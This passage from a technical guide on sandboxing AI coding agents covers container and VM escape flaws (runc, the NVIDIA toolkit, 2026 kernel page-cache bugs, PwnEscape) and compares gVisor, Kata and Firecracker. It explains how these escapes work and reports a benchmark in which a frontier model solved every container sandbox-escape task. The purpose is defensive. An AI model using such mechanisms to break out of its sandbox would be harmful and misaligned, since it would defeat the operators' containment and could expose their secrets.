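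On the laptop, the first service the agent can reach is the proxy, which runs outside the sandbox. If the proxy runs under user ID 1000, a flaw in it could expose the developer's keys and give the agent an unfiltered connection. She can run the proxy under an account that owns nothing else. A host firewall rule for that account could also block access to her local network, which the proxy never needs.

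GitLab's advice applies equally to tool servers that an agent contacts over the network. If a tool server has access to a company's database, the agent may reach that database through the server, even if the allowlist lists only the server.

### Why runtime flaws lead to root

A container runtime with root on the host assembles the file tree, writes kernel settings and starts the first process, all while handling files from an image that an attacker may have prepared. Several escapes came from this combination of root access and untrusted files. The readings from /proc don't reveal such a flaw in advance, so the operator has to compare the runtime's version with those known to be vulnerable.

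| Flaw | Affected versions | Fixed in | Effect of a user namespace without the host's root |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2019-5736 | runc up to 1.0-rc6 | Later runc releases, Docker 18.09.2 | Blocks it |
| CVE-2024-21626 | runc 1.0.0-rc93 to 1.1.11 | runc 1.1.12 | Limits which host files the process can use |
| CVE-2025-31133 | All earlier runc versions | runc 1.2.8, 1.3.3 and 1.4.0-rc.3 | Blocks the escape |
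| CVE-2025-52565 | runc from 1.0.0-rc3 | The same three releases | Blocks the escape |
| CVE-2025-52881 | All earlier runc versions | The same three releases | Not enough if runc itself runs as root |
| CVE-2026-41579 | runc before the fixed releases | runc 1.3.6, 1.4.3 and 1.5.0-rc.3 | Mostly limits it to directories open to everybody |
| CVE-2025-23266 | NVIDIA Container Toolkit up to 1.17.7 | 1.17.8 | Not stated in the advisories |
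| CVE-2026-24260 | NVIDIA Container Toolkit up to 1.19.0 | 1.19.1 | Not stated in the advisories |

The developer's bubblewrap command uses neither runc nor NVIDIA's toolkit, but the table matters to her if she runs the agent in Docker or builds container images from its repository.

### Host files left within reach

CVE-2019-5736 let a container overwrite the runc program on the host, and the next run of that program executed the attacker's code as root. Ubuntu's *CVE-2019-5736* (2019) attributes this to faulty handling of an open file, which left runc's own program file accessible from the container. The attacker needed root inside the container, and someone had to start a container from the attacker's image or attach to one that the attacker had already changed. Aleksa Sarai, a runc maintainer, published a fix that makes runc copy its own program before it enters the container, so the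 original is never exposed.

Sarai (2019) reported in *CVE-2019-5736* that the default AppArmor policy did not stop the attack. SELinux stopped it in only some Fedora packages. A user namespace that excluded the host's root blocked it everywhere, because the program file belonged to a user whom the container's root could not impersonate. LXC, another container tool, had a similar flaw.

In CVE-2024-21626, disclosed in January 2024, runc left a file descriptor for a host directory open while it started the container's process, so a container could begin with its working directory there, outside its own file tree. The fixed release closes such descriptors before it starts the process and checks that the working directory lies inside the container. A user namespace doesn't close the descriptor, but a process that runs as host user 100000 can use only the files that user has permission to access.

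### Paths that change while runc uses them

*runc container breakouts via procfs writes* (Sarai, 2025), published on 5 November 2025, describes three flaws with a different cause. Runc looked up a path inside the container and assumed that it still led to the expected object, but an attacker could have replaced that object. An attacker could use any of the three flaws to escape the container fully, because some files in /proc control the host's kernel.

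Runc hides sensitive files in /proc by mounting the container's /dev/null over each of them. In CVE-2025-31133, runc did not check that /dev/null was the genuine device, so an attacker who substituted something else could get write access to a kernel file. If /dev/null was missing, runc ignored the error and left the file exposed. CVE-2025-52565 is the same mistake in the code that sets up the container's console.

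In both cases, a user namespace stops the attacker from writing to the exposed files, because the host's root owns them. Running as an ordinary user in the container has the same effect, as long as no set-user-ID program can restore root. The developer ran the build as user 1000 with no_new_privs, which would have protected her in both cases, even in a default Docker container.

CVE-2025-52881 is harder to contain than the other two. Runc writes to files in /proc, for example to assign a security label to the new process, and an attacker could redirect such a write to another kernel file. Runc performs the write with its own privileges, so it makes no difference which host user the container's root maps to. Sarai concluded that neither AppArmor nor SELinux protects against the full attack. The flaw could also prevent runc from applying the label, which removed the partial protection that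 AppArmor and SELinux offered against the other two vulnerabilities. With rootless containers, runc lacks the privilege to make most of the harmful writes.

Runc's developers had fixed an earlier form of this flaw in 2019 by checking that the target of the write was a real file in /proc. They knew the check didn't establish which file it was, and were working on a better fix when others reported the problem. Afterwards they examined every write operation in runc and found no other dangerous ones.

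All three attacks require a container with mount settings that the attacker chooses, and a Dockerfile, the list of instructions for building an image, can supply them. If a coding agent edits a Dockerfile in the repository and the developer later builds the image outside the sandbox, the developer's container engine runs the agent's instructions. Reading the changes before building helps, but updating runc and running a rootless build under a separate account are more dependable.

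*runc container breakout vulnerabilities a technical overview* (2025), an article from CNCF, the foundation that hosts Kubernetes, warns that an attacker who escapes from one container in a cluster could go on to compromise the rest. The severity score of 7.3 for each flaw applies to runc itself, and Sarai expects a much higher score for Docker or Kubernetes. Switching to another runtime would not have solved the problem, since crun and youki had similar flaws. LXC's developers regard any container without a user namespace as insecure by design, so they don't treat escapes from one as vulnerabilities.

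A later flaw of the same kind was less serious. *CVE-2026-41579* (Sarai, 2026) describes how an image with a symbolic link in place of /dev could make runc work in a host directory. Runc could then delete a file named ptmx there, or create up to six links with fixed names and targets. Sarai considered an escape unlikely and rated the flaw's severity 3.3 out of 10. Podman and containerd were exposed if they used runc, but Docker was protected because it covers the image's /dev with its own layer.

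With a user namespace, runc could change only the host directories that the container's root user has permission to write to. If that user is mapped to host user 100000, these are in practice the world-writable directories. If a rootless tool maps it to the developer's account instead, they also include the developer's own directories.

The fix makes runc open the /dev directory once and then work on the open directory, without looking up the path again. The November 2025 patches also made runc verify the objects it was using. This approach removes the interval in which an attacker can swap one file for another. Sarai advises users to update to the latest release, as he does for any security fix. He says this is easier than patching an older version, which would also need quite a few other changes.

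Operators who install runc from a distribution should check that distribution's security tracker, because a package with an old version number may already include the fix. In June 2026, Debian's *CVE-2026-41579* page still listed the packages in Debian 12 and 13 as vulnerable, while the testing and unstable branches had the fix. Among the runc project's own releases, 1.2.8 contains the November fixes but not the later fix for CVE-2026-41579, and the project no longer supports 1.1 and earlier.

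### NVIDIA's toolkit and GPU work

Containers that use NVIDIA GPUs need the NVIDIA Container Toolkit, which makes the devices and drivers available inside them. It does this partly through hooks, which are programs the runtime starts while preparing a container. These hooks add privileged code with its own flaws to the launch, so patching runc alone does not secure a GPU machine.

In CVE-2025-23266, the toolkit did not restrict the environment variables that a hook received, according to Zero Day Initiative's *(Pwn2Own) NVIDIA Container Toolkit Environment Variable Handling Local Privilege Escalation Vulnerability* (2025). Environment variables can affect which libraries a program loads, so an attacker could use them to run code on the host. GCVE (2025), which reproduces NVIDIA's record, gives a severity of 9.0 and lists every version up to 1.17.7 as affected, although versions before 1.17.5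 were affected only if they used the Container Device Interface, a standard format for describing devices to a runtime. NVIDIA's GPU Operator, which installs the toolkit on Kubernetes machines, was affected up to version 25.3.0.

Version 1.17.8 of the NVIDIA Container Toolkit fixed the flaw and a second one, CVE-2025-23267, according to Tenable's *NVIDIA Container Toolkit &lt; 1.17.8 Multiple Vulnerabilities (July 2025)*. Neither NVIDIA's record nor the Zero Day Initiative's advisory mentions user namespaces. The attacker's code ran in the hook's context on the host, so a UID map that applies only to the container's processes probably would not have contained it. A rootless engine should reduce the harm, because its hooks run without root privileges on the host.

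The toolkit has since had another serious flaw, CVE-2026-24260, published on 1 July 2026 with a severity of 8.5, according to INCIBE's *CVE-2026-24260* (2026). It is a race in which an attacker changes something after the toolkit checks it but before the toolkit uses it. Two earlier flaws in the toolkit, CVE-2024-0132 and CVE-2025-23359, were races of the same type. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-24260* lists version 1.19.1 as the fix and offers no workaround that meets the company's criteria, so updating is the only practical remedy. SUSE's November 2025 update fixed nine of the toolkit's vulnerabilities at once.

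The developer's agent sends its requests to a model provider, so its sandbox needs no GPU and she can leave out the toolkit. On a shared machine, the administrator should use NVIDIA's runtime only for jobs that need a GPU, not as the default for every container. Those jobs should preferably run on machines that hold no other users' data or credentials.

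## Deciding whether a shared kernel is enough

The host's kernel enforces every layer of the developer's sandbox. It keeps a record in memory for each process. The record holds the process's user ID and capabilities and points to its namespaces, cgroup and filters.

A kernel memory flaw lets a process change data that only the kernel should change. An attacker who can rewrite the kernel's record of the agent's process can give that process user ID 0, all capabilities and the host's own namespaces. The kernel still makes its usual checks, but it bases them on the altered record. Red Hat's *RHSB-2026-009 IPv6 Fragmentation Container Escape* (2026) describes a case from July, CVE-2026-53362, in the code that splits IPv6 packets into fragments. An attacker in a container could use this flaw to read and write any kernel memory, replace their process's credentials, get around SELinux and become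 root on the host.

A seccomp filter or a missing capability can keep the agent from reaching the flawed kernel code, but neither restrains a process that can already write to kernel memory.

Other flaws allow changes to the page cache, the kernel's in-memory copies of files, rather than to the process's record. The developer's sandbox mounts /usr read-only but shares the in-memory copy of each program there with the rest of the laptop. If the agent altered that copy, she or a root service could later run the altered program outside the sandbox. The read-only mount would not prevent this, because the write never passes through it.

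### The flaws of spring and summer 2026

Copy Fail (CVE-2026-31431), the flaw with the 732-byte exploit, is in algif_aead, a module that lets programs use the kernel's encryption code. According to CERT/CC's *Linux kernel contains local privilege escalation vulnerability (Copy Fail)* (2026), an ordinary user could change four bytes at a time in the cached copy of any file they could read. The kernel never wrote the change back to disk, so tools that verify files could miss it.

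A default Docker container could reach the module. The attack needed only an AF_ALG socket, which Docker's profiles allowed, and the altered files were visible to the host and to every container that used the same image layer (Docker, 2026). Docker Engine 29.4.2 added the filter rule against these sockets and blocked the older call socketcall, which broke networking for many 32-bit programs. Version 29.4.3 allows socketcall again and relies on AppArmor or SELinux to block the sockets, since they act when the kernel creates the socket, whichever call requested it. On a host with neither AppArmor nor SELinux, a container can still reach the flaw through socketcall until the operator patches the kernel. Because the developer's build is 64-bit, she has the easier option of blocking all 32-bit system calls in her own filter.

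Dirty Frag consists of two flaws in networking modules, one in the code for ESP, a protocol many VPNs use to encrypt traffic, and one in the code for RxRPC, which serves a distributed filesystem called AFS. Both let a process write to the page cache, and attackers could combine them. Fragnesia is a related flaw in the ESP modules. Red Hat's *RHSB-2026-003 Networking subsystem Privilege Escalation* (2026) states that forbidding unprivileged user namespaces blocks both ESP flaws. The RxRPC flaw, however, needs no new namespace, according to the University of Cologne's *Vulnerabilities CVE-2026-43284 ("Dirty Frag"), and CVE-2026-43500 ("Copy Fail 2"), and CVE-2026-46300*.

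| Flaw | Component | Privilege needed | Could a default Docker container reach it? | Fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy Fail, CVE-2026-31431 | Encryption interface (algif_aead) | Any local user | Yes, before Docker Engine 29.4.3 | Main kernel on 1 April; versions 6.18.22, 6.19.12 and 7.0 |
| Dirty Frag, CVE-2026-43284 | ESP modules | A local user who can create a user namespace | Probably not | After disclosure on 7 May; Ubuntu 24.04 kernel 6.8.0-124 |
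| Dirty Frag, CVE-2026-43500 | RxRPC module | Any local user | Possibly, if the host has the module | The same Ubuntu update; Red Hat's products are not affected |
| Fragnesia, CVE-2026-46300 | ESP modules | A local user who can create a user namespace | Probably not | After disclosure on 13 May; the same Ubuntu update |
| CVE-2026-72018 | DIBS loopback, a virtual device for shared-memory connections | CAP_NET_ADMIN on the host | No, because Docker withholds that capability | July; versions 6.12.97, 6.18.40 and 7.1.5 |

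The two "probably not" entries are inferences from Red Hat's advice, since Docker's default filter blocks the creation of user namespaces. Ubuntu's *Dirty Frag Linux kernel local privilege escalation vulnerability mitigations* (2026) is more cautious and warns that the flaws might allow container escapes, although nobody had published an exploit for that. Ubuntu's *Fragnesia Linux kernel local privilege escalation vulnerability mitigations* (2026) gives the same warning. On 21 May, Kim (2026) announced in *Linux kernel* that the networking maintainers had accepted a patch for the further Dirty Frag variants that were public by then, except Fragnesia, which has its own patch.

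CVE-2026-72018 is in code that once ran only on IBM mainframes. Recent kernels made it available on ordinary PCs, and an AI system from the security company XBOW found that a process could write past the end of a buffer there. Cybernews' *Onslaught of Linux kernel bugs forces cyber pros to rethink security boundaries* describes the required capability, CAP_NET_ADMIN, as system-wide, so holding it only inside a user namespace should not be enough. A container running under Docker's default setup would meet this requirement if the operator had added the capability.

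A strict configuration therefore blocks several of these flaws, but it cannot block a component the agent needs. In September the security firm Depthfirst published research on a flaw in the kernel's Unix sockets that let a process in a container become root on the host. The Hacker News (2026) reported that Ubuntu had no patch at the time. The developer's filter has to allow Unix sockets because the relay to her proxy uses one.

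Linux distributions patched Copy Fail at different speeds. gengstah's *CVE-2026-31431 — Copy Fail* says the fix entered the main kernel on 1 April, four weeks before the researchers published the flaw on 29 April. Two days after publication, Microsoft's *CVE-2026-31431* (2026) warned of a working exploit in the wild. On 27 May, Docker wrote that Debian and Red Hat Enterprise Linux 9 had patched kernels and Ubuntu did not. However, Stanescu's *Fixes available for CVE-2026-31431 (Copy Fail) Linux Kernel Local Privilege Escalation Vulnerability* (2026) explains that on the day of disclosure Ubuntu released an update that disabled the module. Ubuntu's newest release, 26.04, was never vulnerable. An operator who installs such stopgaps promptly can be protected for weeks before a new kernel arrives. A new kernel takes effect only after a restart, and operators needed several restarts in spring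 2026. Red Hat's *Fragnesia and friends* counts four major flaws of this type in about 14 days.

### What the count of 5,976 measures

Depthfirst also counted 5,976 Linux kernel vulnerabilities published since the start of 2026, according to Cybernews, and called the escalation staggering. The figure counts CVE numbers, which the software industry uses to track flaws. Since 2024, the kernel's developers have assigned the kernel's CVE numbers themselves, and in their documentation they describe the team that does this as overly cautious. Almost any kernel bug might be exploitable, and often nobody can tell when the bug is fixed, so the team gives a number to every fix that might affect security.

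Most of these fixes have no known connection to a sandbox. Many are for drivers of hardware that a given machine lacks, or for bugs that at worst crash it. The count includes CVE-2026-72018 for everybody, although Debian's *CVE-2026-72018* shows that Debian 11 and 12 never contained the faulty code. Severity ratings also differ, with OSV's *CVE-2026-72018* (2026) scoring this flaw 7.8 ("high") and Red Hat's *CVE-2026-72018 kernel* (2026) rating it medium.

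The kernel team's CVE notices don't reliably show which flaws are dangerous. The team announced Copy Fail's CVE number on 22 April, a week before the disclosure. *CVE-2026-31431* (Schaumann, 2026) reproduces the notice, which describes the patch as removing unnecessary complexity from the encryption module but doesn't mention that the flaw could let an ordinary user become root.

The count also leaves out flaws that nobody has found or fixed, because the team normally assigns a number only once a fix exists. A year-to-year rise can reflect more bugs, more people and AI systems searching for them, or a looser policy on assigning numbers. Nobody can judge thousands of fixes individually, so it's safer to install every stable kernel update than to pick those that look important.

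### One file read and one network packet

Suppose an agent's test reads a file in the repository and then sends a packet to the package registry. In an ordinary container, the host's kernel handles both operations. It looks up the path, checks permissions and returns the data, then builds and sends the packet. Any system call that the filter permits can reach a flaw in that kernel.

gVisor, which Google developed, puts a second kernel in between. This kernel, the Sentry, is an ordinary program written in Go, a language that prevents many memory errors. It handles the file read as follows:

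1. The test makes a system call, and gVisor passes it to the Sentry instead of letting the host's kernel carry it out.
2. The Sentry looks up the path in its own file tree and checks the permissions.
3. It opens the file on the host through a directory that a helper process has made available, and makes a read call of its own.
4. The host's kernel returns the data to the Sentry, which passes it to the test.

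The Sentry builds the packet with its own network code and passes it to the host's kernel to forward. The host's kernel still does some work in both cases, but it receives requests only from the Sentry, and a seccomp filter restricts the Sentry to a short list of calls. An attacker would normally have to take over the Sentry and then find a flaw in one of the permitted calls.

Firecracker, Amazon's open-source program for running microVMs, relies on the processor to separate the agent from the host. The agent runs in a guest, a virtual machine with its own Linux kernel:

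1. The test asks the guest's kernel for the file. The guest's kernel looks up the path and checks permissions.
2. If it has no copy of the data in memory, it requests the corresponding blocks from a virtual disk.
3. KVM, the part of the host's kernel that runs virtual machines, notifies the Firecracker process on the host.
4. Firecracker reads the blocks from a disk image, which is one large file on the host, and puts them into the guest's memory.

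The path never reaches the host's kernel, which only reads blocks from a single file. But the guest's kernel builds the packet and places it in the queue of a virtual network card. Firecracker then writes the packet to a TAP device, a virtual network interface on the host, and the host's kernel processes it with its firewall and routing code, like other traffic.

Kata Containers runs each container, or each Kubernetes pod, in a small virtual machine, while the operator keeps the usual container images and commands. Packets generally take the same route as with Firecracker, but files can take a different one because Kata can share a host directory with the guest through a filesystem called virtiofs. The guest's kernel sends the file's name to a helper program on the host, which opens the file in the shared directory. The developer can then see the agent's edits at once, but sharing the directory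 gives the agent as much access to it as a bind mount would. Claude Cowork lost the protection of its virtual machine by sharing the Mac's whole file tree this way.

Red Hat tested the difference in July 2026 by running a Copy Fail exploit in three pods that ran the same coding agent. One pod had Kata, one had OpenShell, which combines Landlock with a filtering proxy on the shared kernel, and one had both. The exploit failed in both pods with Kata. In the pod with only OpenShell, it altered a file, and another pod on the same machine could then read the altered version. Red Hat's results table lists this as "host compromised", though the evidence Red Hat describes is the altered file in the other pod.

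The testers also ran a command that sent secrets to an outside server. It succeeded in the pod with only Kata, because a virtual machine forwards this traffic like any other. The proxy blocked it in the other two pods. An agent in a microVM therefore still needs the same network rules and credential handling as one in a container. Red Hat sells the platform used in the tests, but the result follows from how the two products work.

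### What the extra kernel costs

| | gVisor | Kata Containers | Firecracker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start-up | Little more than a container, since the Sentry starts like any program | The guest's kernel has to boot before the container starts | At most 125 milliseconds to the guest's first program, by the project's specification |
| Hardware | No virtualization support needed | Virtualization support needed | Virtualization support needed |
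| Access to the repository | A host directory | A host directory | A disk image, so somebody has to copy files in and out |
| What may fail or slow down | Programs that use calls the Sentry lacks, and builds that open thousands of small files | Containers that need the host's devices or namespaces | Existing container tools, and work on a GPU |

Firecracker's 125-millisecond boot time applies to a minimal guest and excludes preparing a disk image, which can take much longer than the boot for a large repository. These delays matter little to the developer, who gives the agent one sandbox for a whole task, but more to a service that starts a fresh sandbox for every command.

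The hardware requirement can rule out microVMs in the cloud. Many rented servers are themselves virtual machines, and the provider has to permit virtual machines inside them. gVisor works without that permission.

A guest also uses memory less flexibly. Its kernel keeps its own file cache, and the host can't take that memory back unless the guest releases it. An operator who can run 14 agents on a 32 GiB host because most are idle may fit fewer if each has its own kernel.

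### PwnEscape

A virtual machine still depends on the host's kernel, as PwnEscape (CVE-2026-99999) showed in October 2026. Paulos Yibelo of pwn.ai found the flaw during a sandbox security contest run by the hosting company Vercel. iTnews reports that it was in the host's IPv4 networking code, which processes each packet after it leaves the guest, and not in Firecracker or KVM.

A guest can leave a packet's checksum for the host to fill in and specify where in the packet to write it. The host's kernel checked the packet's header before filling in the checksum, so a guest could use that write to change a header that had already passed the check. The kernel then relied on a false length and sent neighbouring host memory back to the guest. Yibelo developed the flaw into an exploit that ran code from the guest as root on the host.

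Amazon Web Services stated on 15 October that the flaw did not affect its EC2, Lambda and Fargate services and that their customers did not need to do anything. Operators who run their own KVM hosts with this type of virtual network card, including Firecracker hosts, have to patch the host's kernel and restart, because the flaw can't be fixed from inside the guest.

Yibelo ran Firecracker as root and without its jailer, the companion program that starts Firecracker under an unprivileged account with namespaces, a restricted file tree and a seccomp filter. Production systems are supposed to use the jailer, so the demonstration doesn't show that an attacker could become root on a properly configured host. But it also doesn't show that the jailer would have stopped Yibelo. According to Cybernews' *Critical Linux kernel vulnerability leads to full KVM escape*, the researchers also achieved limited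 writes to the host kernel's memory, and an attacker who can write there freely can remove the jailer's restrictions.

The fix entered the main kernel on 14 October. Amazon Linux, Debian and Proxmox shipped it, but SUSE and Ubuntu were still preparing their updates at the end of the month. Nobody had confirmed an attack. The kernel's CVE team scored the flaw 9.3, while Red Hat, Amazon and SUSE gave it 8.8 because they assumed an attacker needs some privileges in the guest.

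An operator can reduce microVMs' exposure to such flaws by giving the guest no network card. The agent can instead reach a proxy on the host through vsock, a direct channel between guest and host, much as the developer's sandbox uses a Unix socket. The host's IPv4 code then handles only packets that the proxy creates.

Yibelo's team found the flaw using OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol for most of the reasoning, and spent less than $700 on access to the model. Another researcher reported finding the same flaw in under two hours after seeing only a screenshot of the bounty. Operators should therefore expect that others can work out a flaw from a hint or a patch before every distribution has shipped the fix.

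### Are containers a security boundary?

Depthfirst argues that containers are no longer a security boundary and that administrators should move untrusted work to microVMs. Edera's *The Shared Kernel Is the Real Problem in Container Security* makes a similar case. Depthfirst sells AI-based security products and Edera sells stronger isolation, so both benefit if administrators accept the claim. But they are right that every container on a host depends on one large kernel written mostly in a language that permits memory errors. Copy Fail and the flaw in Unix sockets show what that can lead to, even with Docker's default restrictions in place.

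The evidence suggests that containers offer some protection. Red Hat's article on Fragnesia describes an attempt to break out of a container on the company's OpenShift platform. The attempt gained root inside the container almost immediately but failed to reach the host. Of the five flaws in the table above, only Copy Fail was clearly reachable from a default Docker container. A well-configured container reduces the number of usable flaws, but some remain, so operators still need to patch quickly.

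A container sandbox with known weaknesses gives little protection against a capable agent. *Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* (Marchand, O Cathain and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark by the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, reports that Claude Mythos Preview "saturates" its 18 public tasks, all built on known weaknesses.

Defenders of containers reply that virtual machines share host code too, and they can point to PwnEscape. Ed Woodruff, an engineer who makes videos as Low Level, notes that one researcher alone has found four flaws in KVM. He still considers virtual machines the stronger boundary, because they expose much less code to an attacker and, in his view, the Linux kernel contains far more flaws than KVM. The record for 2026 fits his view. CERT/CC states that Copy Fail can't be used directly to escape from a guest to its host,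 and the same should hold for the other flaws in the table as long as they affect only the guest's kernel.

gVisor publishes its own record, according to which it defended against 24 of the 25 serious kernel flaws it lists for 2026. The project chose the list, from flaws that Google's Kubernetes service had announced, so the ratio may flatter it. It nevertheless suggests that most kernel exploits fail when the agent's calls go to a different kernel, even without a virtual machine.

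A stronger kernel boundary doesn't protect other resources that customers share. In September, Oren Yomtov of Accomplish AI reported a flaw in Cloudflare Containers, which runs programs from many customers on the same servers. According to The Hacker News, the flaw came from how Cloudflare had set up shared disks, and it also affected Cloudflare Sandboxes, which the company sells for running code written by AI agents. An operator who separates customers has to check storage, networks and credentials as carefully as the kernel.

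### Choosing a boundary

The developer's choice depends on how likely the agent is to run an exploit and how much harm an escape could do her. The likelihood is higher if the agent runs code from strangers, and it grows each day her kernel remains vulnerable to a public exploit. A kernel escape can give the agent root, so it could expose every secret on the laptop, including those outside the sandbox's file tree.

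The bubblewrap sandbox under a separate account is a reasonable choice for work on her own repository if she installs kernel updates and restarts within a few days. When an exploit is public and her distribution has neither a fix nor a stopgap, she should move the agent to a microVM or stop using it until the distribution releases one. In the table, "any" means the answer doesn't change the choice.

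| Source of the code | Secrets on the host | Other tenants | Kernel patches | Suitable boundary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own repository and familiar packages | None of value | None | Within days | A container or bubblewrap with all its layers |
| Own repository and familiar packages | Personal keys | None | Within days | The same, under a separate account |
| Own repository and familiar packages | Personal keys | None | After weeks, or no fix yet for a public exploit | gVisor if it blocks the flaw, otherwise a microVM |
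| Strangers' pull requests or unfamiliar packages | Personal keys or access to production systems | None | Any | A microVM that receives none of the secrets |
| Any | None, on a rented virtual machine that serves one task | None | Any | A container, if the operator deletes the machine afterwards |
| Many customers | Customers' data | Yes | Within days, on the host as well as in the guests | A microVM for each customer, with the jailer and separate storage |
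| Agents that search for or test exploits | None | None | Within days | A microVM on a dedicated machine without outside network access |
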